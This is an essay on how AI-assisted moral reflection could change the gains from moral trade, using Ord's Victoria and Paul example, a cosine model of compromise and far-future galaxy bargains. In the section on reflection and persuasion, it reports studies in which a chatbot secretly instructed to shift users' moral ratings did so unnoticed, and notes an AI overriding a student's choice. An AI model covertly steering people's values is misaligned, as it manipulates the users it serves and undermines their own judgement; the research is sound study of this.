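# Would AI-assisted moral reflection enlarge or shrink the gains from moral trade?

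## Moral trade and three things reflection could do to it

Moral trade is trade that is worthwhile because the people involved have different moral views. For example, a vegetarian and a donor to poverty charities can each do something small for the other's cause, and both can end up thinking they have made the world better. The philosopher Toby Ord named the idea in *Moral Trade* (2015).

People made moral trades before the practice had a name. A senator who holds the balance of power votes for a government's bills in exchange for the policy she cares about most. During the 2000 US presidential election, websites such as Nader Trader helped supporters of the minor candidate Ralph Nader in closely fought states swap votes with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones. Gore gained votes where they could affect the result, and Nader got votes that counted equally towards the 5 percent of the national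 vote he needed for federal funding. Yet Ord finds very little trade of this kind compared with trade in ordinary goods, and almost no institutions to support it.

AI systems could change the values that such deals depend on. People already ask chatbots moral questions, and more capable systems could discuss the facts, arguments and objections with them at greater length than most human advisers have time for. Someone who thinks that hard about her values may end up with different ones, or hold the same ones differently, and a deal that suited her before may no longer suit her.

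### Victoria and Paul

Ord's main example concerns two close friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of animals in the meat industry as much as she can. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He likes many vegetarian dishes but mostly eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. He is also a contractualist (roughly, someone who thinks morality rests on principles that people could agree on with one another), and he doesn't think animals count morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Either can call it off at any time, and they check on it only by asking each other once a year.

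Paul would never give up meat for the animals' sake. He does it because Victoria, in return, gives several hundred dollars a year to a cause he cares about deeply, which he thinks is well worth the inconvenience. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities and would not give 1 percent of her income for that cause alone. She agrees because the trade roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering for a modest sum.

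The deal works because each of them gives up something that matters little to them but a lot to the other. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc treats this indifference as a productive asset, because the less Paul cares about his diet, the less he sacrifices by giving Victoria what she wants.

Ord defines moral trade as "Trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views." This excludes some trades that both parties may think make the world better. If the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign, for example, the trade is possible because of their different needs, not their moral views. Surprisingly, the definition can include trades between people who hold the same moral theory. Suppose Mary and Susan both believe that a person owes special care to her own family. Since the theory directs Mary to care for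 Mary's family and Susan to care for Susan's, Ord counts this as a difference in moral views, and the two could trade on it.

He divides moral trades into pure and mixed. A trade is pure if both parties regard the result as morally better, as Victoria and Paul do, even though each also makes a small personal sacrifice. If Victoria instead paid a stranger to stop eating meat, the trade would be mixed, because she would gain morally and the stranger would gain only personally.

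Pure trade does not require views as compatible as theirs. In Ord's second example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity. They notice that the two gifts would cancel out, and both give to Oxfam instead. Agreeing about Oxfam is enough for them to trade, even though they disagree completely about guns.

### Ord's diagram

Ord plots every option open to the two parties, whether they act separately or together, as a point on a graph. A point's height shows how choiceworthy the option is on the first party's moral view, and its distance to the right shows how choiceworthy it is on the second's. One point is the default, which is what happens if the parties make no deal.

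This example uses invented numbers for Victoria and Paul, which include both the moral gains and the small personal sacrifices. The default is zero for both of them.

| Option | Victoria's score | Paul's score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal (the default) | 0 | 0 |
| Paul gives up meat, Victoria gives nothing extra | 10 | −1 |
| Victoria gives 1 percent, Paul goes on eating meat | −2 | 5 |
| Paul gives up meat half the time, Victoria gives 0.5 percent | 4 | 2 |
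| The full deal | 8 | 4 |

An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other. Of the five options, the two one-sided ones and the full deal are Pareto optimal. But Paul would refuse the first one-sided option and Victoria the second, because each would be worse off than with no deal. Both would accept only the options above and to the right of the default, which are the half deal and the full deal, and the full deal is better for both.

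The gains from trade are the distances from the default to the option they choose, 8 for Victoria and 4 for Paul. Ord calls such a distance "moral surplus". Each scale belongs to one moral view and there is no set exchange rate between them, so these figures don't mean that Victoria gains twice as much as Paul.

Often several good options lie in that upper right region, so the parties have something to haggle over. If Victoria gave 2 percent, and her costs and Paul's gains doubled, the scores would become 6 and 9. She would do worse than under the full deal and he would do better, but both would still do better than with no deal. Depending on how they negotiate, they may settle on a poor option like the half deal or fail to agree at all.

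The region can also look empty when it isn't. Ord imagines two people who each have a project for Sunday afternoon. They would get more done by working together on either one, but each would slightly rather work alone on their own project than join the other's. No fixed choice of project is better for both than working alone. Tossing a coin to decide which project they share might be better for both, and so might a donation by one of them to a charity the other chooses.

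The gains from a moral trade are measured against what each person would have done without it, which is partly a guess. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria got nothing in return for her 1 percent. She needs to be confident that he wasn't, which Ord calls counterfactual trust, and he thinks the lack of it is a big obstacle to realising the full gains from moral trade. Reflection makes the guess harder because it can change what Paul would do without a deal.

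### Reflection and persuasion

AI-assisted reflection means thinking through one's moral views with AI systems that supply facts, arguments, objections and simulated deliberation. Chatbots already do something close to a modest version of this. *Design Sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes one called "reflection scaffolding", a patient Socratic coach that lets the user do most of the talking and pushes back when something seems wrong. It would help people separate what they want from what they think they ought to want, and leave the decision to them.

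Lukas Gloor's essay *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes an ideal setting for moral thought, in which a person has a superintelligent adviser that tries to give value-neutral advice. She can question simulated historical figures, or run copies of her younger self who read the same philosophers in a different order. She chooses the experiments and decides when to stop. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a future in which each person could run billions of such processes, each simulating millions of years of thought.

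Several philosophers of technology distinguish AI-assisted reflection from being talked into something by asking who does the deciding. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI can do more than human teachers to improve people morally, but only if it strengthens their capacity to decide for themselves without intervening in their behaviour. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, worries about "value hijacking" by personalised advisers. He proposes an adviser that reasons with the user and makes her face the gaps between the values she states, the values she aspires to and the way she behaves.

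In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) turned a distinction like this into a rating scale and applied it to 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. At the harmless end, a user asks what a good person does when a friend is in an abusive relationship, the AI asks what matters most to her, and she works out her own answer. At the other end, a user leaves all moral judgement to the AI, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". A single exchange can fall in between, as when a student torn between engineering and art asks what to do and the AI flatly replies that the student's parents are right and art leads to unemployment.

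Distortion could occur in the severe cases, which made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. It is much harder to tell whether someone's values were in fact overridden, because a transcript seldom shows what those values were. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed instance.

Asking the person doesn't settle it either. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a neutral one. The instructed chatbot pushed ratings above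 the midpoint down and ratings below it up. Mild judgements rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 right after the conversation and 4.7 two weeks later. Harsh ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. Ratings barely moved after the neutral conversations.

The participants found the two bots equally convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that they hadn't noticed the push, though this evidence is indirect and comes from a small sample. The result matters for moral trade because the bot always pushed towards the middle, which brought harsh and mild judgements closer together. An observer who saw only the ratings could easily have mistaken this for people coming to agree through reflection.

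The best test for telling reflection from persuasion seems to be whether anyone chose the conclusion in advance. If an animal charity had built Paul's adviser to make people vegetarian, his change of heart would be persuasion, however good the arguments were. The distinction is a matter of degree, though, and few real cases will be purely one or the other. Gloor points out that even an adviser designed to be neutral has to choose its wording, and that the order in which a person meets new considerations can affect her conclusions.

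### Convergence, clarification and hardening

Suppose that Victoria and Paul do reflect, each with an honest AI adviser, before they have made any deal.

**Convergence** happens when reflection brings the parties' moral views closer together. Paul asks for the strongest objections to his contractualism and can't answer one of them: infants can't agree to principles either, and he has never doubted that they count. He concludes that animals count too and stops eating meat. Victoria reviews the evidence on poverty, decides that she has been giving far too little, and sets aside 1 percent of her income. Each now does unprompted what the other would have traded for, so they have nothing left to trade. On Pelc's account they should be pleased, because a party to a moral trade would always prefer that the other side shared their beliefs. He thinks this sets moral trade apart from ordinary trade,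 in which someone who likes blueberries is better off if other people prefer raspberries.

**Clarification** is reflection that shows the parties what they value and what the facts are, without making their values converge. Suppose Victoria discovers that, by her own standard, most of the suffering behind Paul's meals comes from chicken and eggs and very little from beef. Paul realises that beef is the only meat he would miss, and learns that one of his charities does several times as much good per dollar as the others. He still thinks animals don't matter, and she still ranks poverty well below them. But they can now make a better deal, in which he gives up chicken and eggs but keeps eating beef, and she gives her 1 percent to that more effective charity. The original deal would have let him eat as many eggs as he liked.

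**Hardening** happens when reflection leaves the parties less able or less willing to accept any compromise. Victoria might come to believe that killing an animal for food is as wrong as killing a person. Her arrangement with Paul would then seem to her like paying a man to stop beating his children. She would argue with Paul but refuse to pay him, even though he would still be willing to trade. Reflection can also make a party unable to trade. Ord notes that people cannot offer an act they believe is forbidden as their side of a trade, and reflection may lead them to believe that more acts are forbidden.

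Hardening need not be a failure of reflection. In Gloor's terms, some people reflect conservatively, guarding certain opinions until they become convictions, and even the most open-minded reflection has to settle questions if it is to end. Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election and found large majorities open to moral trades over party politics and over abortion, but people with stronger views were significantly less willing. He compared people who already held strong or weak views, so his surveys don't show whether reflection makes views stronger.

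One person can go through more than one of these changes. Paul might come round on animals while his views on poverty set hard.

On a simple view, convergence ends moral trade by removing the differences it depends on, clarification improves it by helping people understand what they want and what they would have to give up, and hardening prevents it by making people unwilling to deal. Each of these claims needs testing. People who share a moral goal may still have reasons to trade, and someone who refuses one bargain may accept another. It is also hard to say that a deal has improved when the values used to judge it have changed too.

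## How the gains depend on the distance between two moral views

Convergence, clarification and hardening all change how far apart two people's moral views are, or how much either of them loses by moving towards the other. Moral trade depends on disagreement, but the gains must be largest somewhere between near agreement and complete opposition. People who nearly agree, like Victoria and Paul after their views converged, have little left to trade, and people who want exactly opposite things have nothing to offer each other. On Ord's diagram, the options lie close to a line that rises to the right when two views are similar, and close to a line that falls when they are opposed.

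### A model with two arrows

A small model makes this more precise. It is an illustration, not a published result.

Two people's moral ideals can be represented as arrows, with the angle between them, θ, as the distance between their views. Each person has one unit of resources. Each way of spending a unit is also an arrow, and its value to a person is the cosine of its angle from her ideal. A unit is worth 1 to her if it is spent exactly as she would like, 0.87 if it is spent 30° from her ideal, 0.5 at 60°, 0 at 90° and −1 at 180°. Beyond 90°, the spending makes the world worse in her view.

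Without a deal, each person spends her unit on her own ideal. She gets 1 from her unit and cos θ from the other person's, for a total of 1 + cos θ.

Suppose both people fund the use halfway between their ideals. It lies θ/2 from each ideal, so each person gets 2c, where c = cos(θ/2). Without the deal, each gets 1 + cos θ, which equals 2c². Each person therefore gains 2c − 2c², or 2c(1 − c), from the deal.

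| Angle between the ideals | Each person's value with no deal | Each person's value with the halfway deal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 60° | 1.50 | 1.73 | 0.23 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 150° | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 60°, each person moves her own unit 30° away from her ideal, which lowers its value to her by 0.13. In return, the other person's unit moves from 60° to 30° away from her ideal, which raises its value to her by 0.37. Both gain because the cosine falls slowly near its peak and faster further out, so a person loses little by first moving away from her own ideal and gains much more when someone far away moves the same distance toward it.

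The gain is largest when c is one half, at an angle of 120°. Much of that gain comes from stopping harm, because each person values the other's unit at −0.5 before the deal and at 0.5 afterwards. At 180°, whatever pleases one person displeases the other equally, so they have nothing to trade.

A smaller gain from trade doesn't mean a worse outcome. If two people move from 90° apart to 60° apart, their gain from a deal falls from 0.41 to 0.23, but the value each gets with the deal rises from 1.41 to 1.73. (This treats the two scales as comparable before and after the change, which is a big assumption.)

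### Hybrid goods

The halfway use is a simple example of a hybrid good, a single use of resources that scores well on two moral views. Forethought gives the example of one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. Acting separately, the groups would devote half of the resources to beings who are blissful but not especially wise, and half to beings who are wise but not especially blissful. They could instead create one shared society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

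Suppose two people each have one unit to spend, and each values a unit spent on her own ideal at 1, a unit spent on the other person's ideal at v, and a unit spent on the best hybrid at h. Without a deal, each gets 1 + v. If both fund the hybrid, each gets 2h. The deal is therefore worth making when h is greater than (1 + v)/2, which means the hybrid is worth more to each person than the average of her own ideal and the other person's. This condition doesn't require representing moral views as arrows.

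If bliss and wisdom are at right angles in the arrow model, v is 0 and h is 0.71. Forethought thinks the same resources can sometimes satisfy two views almost fully, even when the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other, which would put h close to 1. The distance between the two ideals doesn't tell us whether the arrow model or Forethought is right, because that depends on how many more resources it takes to make a mind both wise and blissful than to make it only one of these, and nobody knows that yet.

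Some moral concerns hardly compete for resources. As with Victoria and Paul, each person can serve the other's cause while still serving their own, so h is again close to 1. Pelc calls these "pet issues", meaning that a person cares intensely about one issue and is indifferent to the rest.

Pelc claims that a population in which everyone has a different pet issue could, through trade, reach the same total moral welfare as a population in full agreement. Everyone would help with everyone else's cause in return for help with their own. This requires that trade have no costs and that the issues not overlap at all. He also concedes that a population working on a single shared cause might achieve more through scale. His case still shows how much the arrow model leaves out, because in that model two people always divide a fixed stock of resources between competing uses.

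### Exacting values

The cosine falls slowly at small angles, so a use of resources 20° away from someone's ideal keeps 94 percent of its value to her. Raising the cosine to the 20th power, for angles up to 90°, represents people who are much harder to please. A use 10° away then keeps 74 percent of its value, and one 20° away keeps 29 percent.

| Angle between the ideals | No deal | Halfway deal | Change, exacting values | Change, plain cosine |
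|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.74 | 1.85 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| 20° | 1.29 | 1.47 | +0.18 | +0.03 |
| 25° | 1.14 | 1.24 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 30° | 1.06 | 1.00 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0.002 | −1.00 | +0.41 |

Exacting people with similar moral views gain more from a deal than easygoing people whose views are equally far apart. At 20° the gain is 0.18 for exacting people and 0.03 for easygoing people, because exacting people lose so much when the other person's unit goes to something slightly different from what they themselves value most. From just past 28°, though, the halfway use would leave both exacting people worse off than no deal, and at 90° it is almost worthless to both.

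A much smaller deal is still possible at 30°. If each person turns her own unit only 3° towards the other's ideal, she loses about 0.027 on that unit. She gains 0.043 on the other person's unit, which is now 27° from her ideal instead of 30°, so each ends up 0.016 better off.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) explains how the gains from cooperation depend on the shape of the Pareto frontier, the set of options where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The paper is about agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot affect one another, but the same geometry applies to any bargain. Someone who has been spending entirely on her own values loses almost nothing from her first small concession, so some gain is usually available. But if the frontier bends sharply at the default, where each side spends only on its own values, the best deals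 lie very close to it and barely any trade is possible.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example of a modest deal. One person controls a galaxy and wants its inhabitants to be as free as possible, and another controls a galaxy and wants maximum pleasure. The second person adds freedom where it only slightly reduces pleasure, and in return the first adds pleasure where it only slightly reduces freedom.

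In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects linear values, on which twice the resources are worth twice as much, to be very exacting. On a linear view every parcel of resources counts separately, so there must be some best way to arrange a parcel, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be the size of a planet, or it might be a brief experience of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. MacAskill thinks that value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, like wealth and city size, with a few arrangements far better than nearly all the others. If so, almost any departure from the ideal would lose most of the value.

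The evidence for this is thin. MacAskill cites a preliminary survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's memories of their own lives are weak evidence about how the value of a galaxy changes when its owner compromises.

Because there are so many possible arrangements, the best one is probably far better than a typical one, but two people also have more chances to find a hybrid that both rate highly. Which effect matters more depends on whether the features one person wants use up resources that the other person's features need. Bliss and wisdom might fit in the same mind, but two people with different ideas of the most efficient possible bliss would find it harder to combine what they want, since resources used for one kind of bliss can't be used for the other.

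### Why two linear views can at most double their value

Suppose two people have linear values, each controls a galaxy, and neither values what the other does with theirs. Without trade, each gets 1 unit of value. The best imaginable deal would turn both galaxies into something both people consider perfect, so each would get 2. In Forethought's example, a hybrid gives each person 99.999 percent of the possible value in both galaxies, and trade still only about doubles what they had.

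Two people with purely linear views gain nothing by swapping galaxies, because each values a galaxy the same wherever it is and however many others they already have. The whole gain has to come from finding a better use for their combined resources, which are only twice what each person started with. Hybrid goods are therefore the main hope for trade between linear views, and they have to be very good. If exacting values keep h, the value of a hybrid good relative to a person's ideal use of the same resources, at or below one half, and each person finds the other's ideal worthless, there is no gain.

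The limit assumes that neither person regards the other's spending as harmful. In the arrow model, the deal multiplies each person's value by 1/c, which is 1.41 at 90°, exactly 2 at 120°, and nearly 4 at 150°. At 150°, the halfway deal gives each person only 0.52, but without it the other's harmful spending would have left her with 0.13. For people who are hostile to each other's projects, the multiplier mostly reflects how bad the default was.

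A twofold gain is large by everyday standards, but much smaller than the gains people have claimed for moral trade in the far future. Those larger gains need some other source, such as a shared good that very many people value, or a party that doesn't want most of what it has.

### Dividing the galaxies

In an example from Forethought, most people have common-sense moral views and would be almost completely satisfied by a very good society in the Milky Way. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy that people can reach, so both get a future close to the best they can imagine.

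MacAskill estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so the utilitarians give up about one 20-billionth of what they could have had. If they started with a 1 percent share of the galaxies, the deal multiplies their value nearly a hundredfold. The gain can exceed the twofold limit because that limit applies to two linear views with equal shares. Here one side has easily satisfied values, which a small share of resources meets almost completely, so it can give up nearly all of its share with little loss by its own standards.

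The common-sense majority's gain from the deal is less obvious. If it already held 99 percent of the galaxies, including the Milky Way, it was about as well off as it could be before any trade. To gain, it must be offered something it wants and doesn't yet have. Forethought lists several possibilities. One group may care more about our own solar system, or want goods soon for people alive now, while another may be indifferent to both. Some people may value rocky planets warm enough to live on, and others beautiful regions of space.

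The groups may also differ in their attitudes to risk, which matters because even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Someone with easily satisfied values would trade a large but uncertain claim to distant galaxies for a small, certain claim nearby, and someone whose values are linear in resources would take the other side of the trade.

These trades depend on diminishing returns, where each extra unit spent on the same thing adds less. They don't need a hybrid good, and they don't appear in the arrow model, where every unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Treutlein studies milder cases of diminishing returns. Suppose two people each run a separate place with one unit of resources, both care about what happens in both places, and the value of spending on a cause in one place grows with the square root of the amount. If each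 spends everything on her own cause at home, she gets 1. If both split their spending evenly between the two causes, each gets 0.71 in each place, or 1.41 in all. When returns diminish faster, as with logarithmic values, Treutlein finds larger gains.

The division of galaxies works smoothly only if the common-sense group doesn't much mind what others do far away. One reason for doubt is that fewer people may have such easily satisfied values than it seems. MacAskill thinks that many values that look limited are exacting in another way, because they count good and bad things separately. On one natural version of such a view, the future falls short of half its possible value if as little as one part in 10²² of the resources goes to something bad, which is about one star system's worth in the whole reachable universe. Someone with this view could not be content with the Milky Way while total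 utilitarians did as they liked everywhere else, and would want a say in what happened there.

The other doubt is about timing. Many people may want a comfortable life first, which is easy to satisfy, and then more of something without limit, so that their values are linear beyond that point. MacAskill notes that if such people bargained now, they might get most of what they want from the comfortable life alone. Once they are very rich, only the linear part remains, which nobody can satisfy easily. They would then be bargaining under the twofold limit, though their values had not changed.

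### Small differences between similar views

Forethought gives an example in which Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship is very important but worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob look much closer to each other than either is to Claudia, yet Forethought thinks Claudia probably has more to gain from trade with either of them than they have from trade with each other. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship two deities at once, so they can't form a hybrid. The essay calls this the "narcissism of small differences", a phrase from Freud.

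Claudia could, for instance, offer Annie a restored forest in which to hold her services, and Annie might lose nothing by it. Bob can't offer Annie anything like that within worship itself. A shrine to both deities might seem worse to each of them than two separate shrines.

In the arrow model, Annie and Bob are like the exacting pair at 30°. The angle between them is small, but their values fall off so steeply that both prefer no deal to the halfway use. The gain therefore depends on the size of the angle relative to how quickly value falls as one moves away from the ideal. Two theologians may be further apart in this sense than a theologian and a botanist. Reflection could change the angle or the rate of fall, and it is an open question whether it would make people's values more exacting.

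People who share a value can still trade if they give it different weight. Pelc discusses the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other rich countries pay to reduce deforestation in Brazil. Brazilians may also value the rainforest for its own sake, but they are poorer and have more urgent uses for the land. With Norway's money, Brazil keeps more forest than it would have on its own and gets more development than the cleared land would have brought. The trade can continue until another hectare of forest is worth the same amount of money to both sides. An early model for such deals was a 1987 swap in which the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return.

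Norway and Brazil can compromise because they can settle on an intermediate number of hectares of forest. Annie and Bob might be able to do the same if they disagreed about how much time to spend on worship rather than whom to worship.

### Unequal shares and more than two parties

So far each person has had the same resources. Suppose instead that the ideals are at right angles and one person holds three units while the other holds one. With no deal they get 3 and 1. If they put all four units into the halfway use, each gets 2.83, so the person with three units will refuse unless the compromise lies closer to her ideal.

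How much closer depends on how they bargain. The Nash bargaining solution, a common answer in bargaining theory, picks the deal with the largest product of the two gains. Multiplying all of one person's scores by ten doesn't change the result, which is useful when there is no exchange rate between two moral scales. In this example it picks a use about 29° from the stronger person's ideal, and the two get about 3.51 and 1.92.

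Treutlein also describes an asymmetric version, in which each person's gain is raised to a power that reflects their bargaining weight. With weights of three quarters and one quarter, the results are about 3.69 and 1.55. The weaker person still gains proportionally more in both cases, because someone who holds a quarter of the resources could at best quadruple her value, while someone who holds three quarters could at best increase hers by a third.

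Hybrid goods are harder to find with more than two people. Suppose a hundred people have ideals that are all at right angles to one another. If they all fund the use in the exact middle, each person considers it only a tenth as good as her own ideal, but she gets a hundred units instead of one, which is a tenfold gain. This assumes that a use's value to someone falls only as the cosine of its angle from her ideal. If value falls off much faster than that, even three people would find the middle nearly worthless. Forethought notes that a hundredfold gain from hybrids would require one good that is nearly the best possible for a hundred value systems, and doesn't expect such a good to exist in most cases. Gains can grow with numbers much more easily when everybody values the same good a little.

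Larger groups also allow trades that no pair could make. Treutlein notes that one person may help a second, who helps a third, who helps the first. Trading in larger groups can raise the total gains, but it can also let some people benefit without helping anyone.

A deal between two people can also hurt a third. Suppose three people's ideals point 120° apart. With no deal, each person gets 1 from her own unit and −0.5 from each of the others, for a total of 0. If two of them agree to put their units toward the use halfway between their ideals, each rises to 0.5. That use points directly away from the third person's ideal, so he falls from 0 to −1. No deal can raise the total of the three scores, which is always 0 in this arrangement.

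Treutlein shows that this is a general problem. Two parties who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Sometimes every agreement among all the parties either leaves someone no better off than the default or gives a smaller group a reason to break away. We therefore can't tell from the gains of a trade between two moral views how people outside the trade will judge it.

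### A third good that both sides like

People with opposed views can sometimes cooperate on something unrelated to their disagreement, as Rebecca and Christopher did when they gave to Oxfam instead of the two gun charities. If their ideals point in exactly opposite directions, the arrow model can't represent this without a third good, because any arrow that leans towards one ideal leans away from the other.

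Suppose a unit spent on this third good is worth g to each person, so that each gets 2g if both fund it. At 180° the default is worth nothing, so any positive g makes the deal worthwhile. At 120° the third good beats the default once g is more than 0.25, and the halfway use once g is more than 0.5. At 60° these thresholds rise to 0.75 and 0.87. So people whose views are far apart can gain from funding a good they both value only a little, but the closer their views are, the more they must value it, and at 60° they must value it almost as much as their own.

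The third good also gives exacting people a way to trade. Two of them whose views are 90° apart gain nothing from the halfway use, but both would gain from any third good that each considers more than half as good as their own ideal. That standard may be hard to meet if MacAskill is right about fat tails.

Such a good has to lie outside the dispute. Pelc searched the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, for the views least connected to party politics, and found them in nature conservation and in human and animal health and welfare. He argues that polarisation makes this search harder. Polarisation moves people further apart on a given issue, and it also merges many issues into one, so that a person's party predicts her opinion on almost everything. Only the second change removes third causes. Pelc's examples are climate change and vaccination, which were not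 originally partisan but have since lined up with party.

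## When reflection brings moral views together

Convergence may not always end moral trade. When Victoria and Paul's views converged, neither needed the other's promise anymore, but the example assumed that they came to want the same things, that they cared enough to act, and that neither kept special duties or private wishes that the other didn't share.

Reflection could bring people together without doing all of this. People might agree on a goal but do nothing about it, accept the same theory but find that it gives them different duties, or come to share a goal but care far more about their private ones. In each case they still have something to trade, and the last group may have much more to gain from a deal than people who disagree about everything.

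### Full agreement

In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Forethought accepts that full convergence leaves nothing to trade, because people would spend all their resources on the shared goals anyway. People who fully agree can still fail to coordinate. If Victoria and Paul both send money to a charity that has room for only one of the gifts, the other gift is wasted. But they can avoid this with a phone call, and neither has to offer anything in return.

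Full agreement is demanding because it has to cover both how much each goal matters and what each person wants for herself. If Victoria and Paul agreed about every question in ethics but each wanted a nicer house, they would still want different things. In the comments on *effective altruism and free riding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author points out that people with identical moral values can still fail to fund what they all want if they are also somewhat selfish.

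### The same theory with different duties

Ord's Mary and Susan hold the same theory, which tells each of them to put her own family first. Suppose they were once impartial and came to this theory through reflection. Each has three free hours and an elderly father who lives an hour's drive away, next door to the other woman. If each visits her own father, he gets one hour of company because she spends the other two driving. If they visit each other's fathers instead, both men get three hours.

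As impartial people, Mary and Susan would each have visited the man next door without a promise from the other. Now each needs that promise, so their convergence has created a moral trade.

This works only if Mary's duty is to see that her father has company. If her duty is to visit him herself, Susan's visits don't fulfill it. Ord gives a similar case, a theory that strictly forbids each person to lie but gives her no duty concerning other people's lies. Two people who hold it have different duties, and he thinks this could open up interesting trades. For example, Mary and Susan might each have promised to keep a secret and dread a phone call that would force her to lie or break the promise. If they answer each other's phones, both can truthfully say that they don't know.

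Sharing a theory like this also rules out some trades. Ord notes that someone might think she must not lie to prevent suffering but may persuade another person to lie for that purpose. If the other person has come to hold the same theory, he will refuse.

### Agreeing and doing nothing about it

Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief must motivate the person who holds it. Internalists think someone who comes to believe that stealing is wrong must become at least somewhat more averse to it. Externalists think she could believe it and be just as ready to steal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a problem that arises on either view. If externalism is true, a whole society could come to hold the correct moral view and behave as before. If internalism is true, people may prefer not to learn something that would make them act against their own interests, much as some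 people dislike lectures about giving to charity.

People may also reject the conclusions their own reflection would lead them to. In Forethought's example, you might suspect that after countless years of moral reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special weight, but buy your partner a birthday present anyway.

A trade depends on what people will do, so a change of belief alone may leave it intact. In the invented scores for Victoria and Paul, Paul lost 1 point by giving up meat and gained 5 points from her gift of 1 percent of her income, so he would have accepted any gift above 0.2 percent. Suppose reflection convinces him that animals matter but moves him only a little, so that he would now lose half a point by giving up meat. He still won't do it unprompted, but he will do it for any gift above 0.1 percent. As their views converge and he comes to care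 more, Victoria can give less and less, until he gives up meat without a gift.

It is less clear that this is still moral trade, since Victoria and Paul now agree that eating meat is wrong and differ only in how much that motivates them. Ord deliberately uses the term "moral views" instead of "moral beliefs" or "moral preferences", and thinks the theory works the same way for either. If views can be preferences, the two still have different moral views, and their exchange still counts as moral trade.

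Greater wealth may not close the gap between moral belief and action, even though people who have everything they want for themselves can afford to be generous. Forethought puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. A 5 percent real return on that would be $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not greatly increase the share that people spend on altruistic ends. It is even weaker evidence about whether people who agree on what is right would lack the motivation to act on it, because the figures don't show how much billionaires think they ought to give.

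### A goal that everyone shares a little

Some people don't act because they can't be sure others will, not because they are weakly motivated. Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, observed that if the sight of poverty distresses him, he benefits equally whether he or someone else pays to relieve it. People might therefore all be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did", but not as much without that assurance. Friedman, though a leading defender of free markets, accepted this as a reason for governments to act against poverty.

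Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about herself as much as about all the peasants put together. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about herself, so she values a dollar given away at only a hundredth of a dollar kept. If a tax took a dollar from every noble and gave the money to the peasants, they would gain a thousand dollars, which each noble values at ten times the dollar she loses. Every noble would therefore vote for the tax, even though none would give on her own.

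Christiano was answering the libertarian David Friedman, who had argued that private gifts could feed the hungry as well as taxes could.

A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons and whose benefits nobody can keep from anyone who values it, such as less poverty or an end to factory farming. Forethought applies the idea to a distant future in which a million people each own a galaxy. Each person can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with a shared good that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person's values are linear, and she values a galaxy of self-simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good.

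Without a deal, each person simulates herself and gets 1 unit of value. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to her per galaxy, or 1,000 units. This thousandfold gain far exceeds the twofold limit on trade between two linear views. Unlike a hybrid good, a shared good only has to be worth a little to each person, provided there are enough people.

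Forethought's example can also show what happens as reflection makes people care more about the shared good. In this table the population is still a million and a galaxy of self-simulations is still worth 1.

| Worth of a galaxy of the shared good | Each person's value with no deal | Each person's value if all fund the shared good | Gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One two-millionth | 1 | 0.5 | None |
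| One thousandth | 1 | 1,000 | 999 |
| One tenth | 1 | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 990,000 | 989,999 |
| 1.01 | 1,010,000 | 1,010,000 | 0 |

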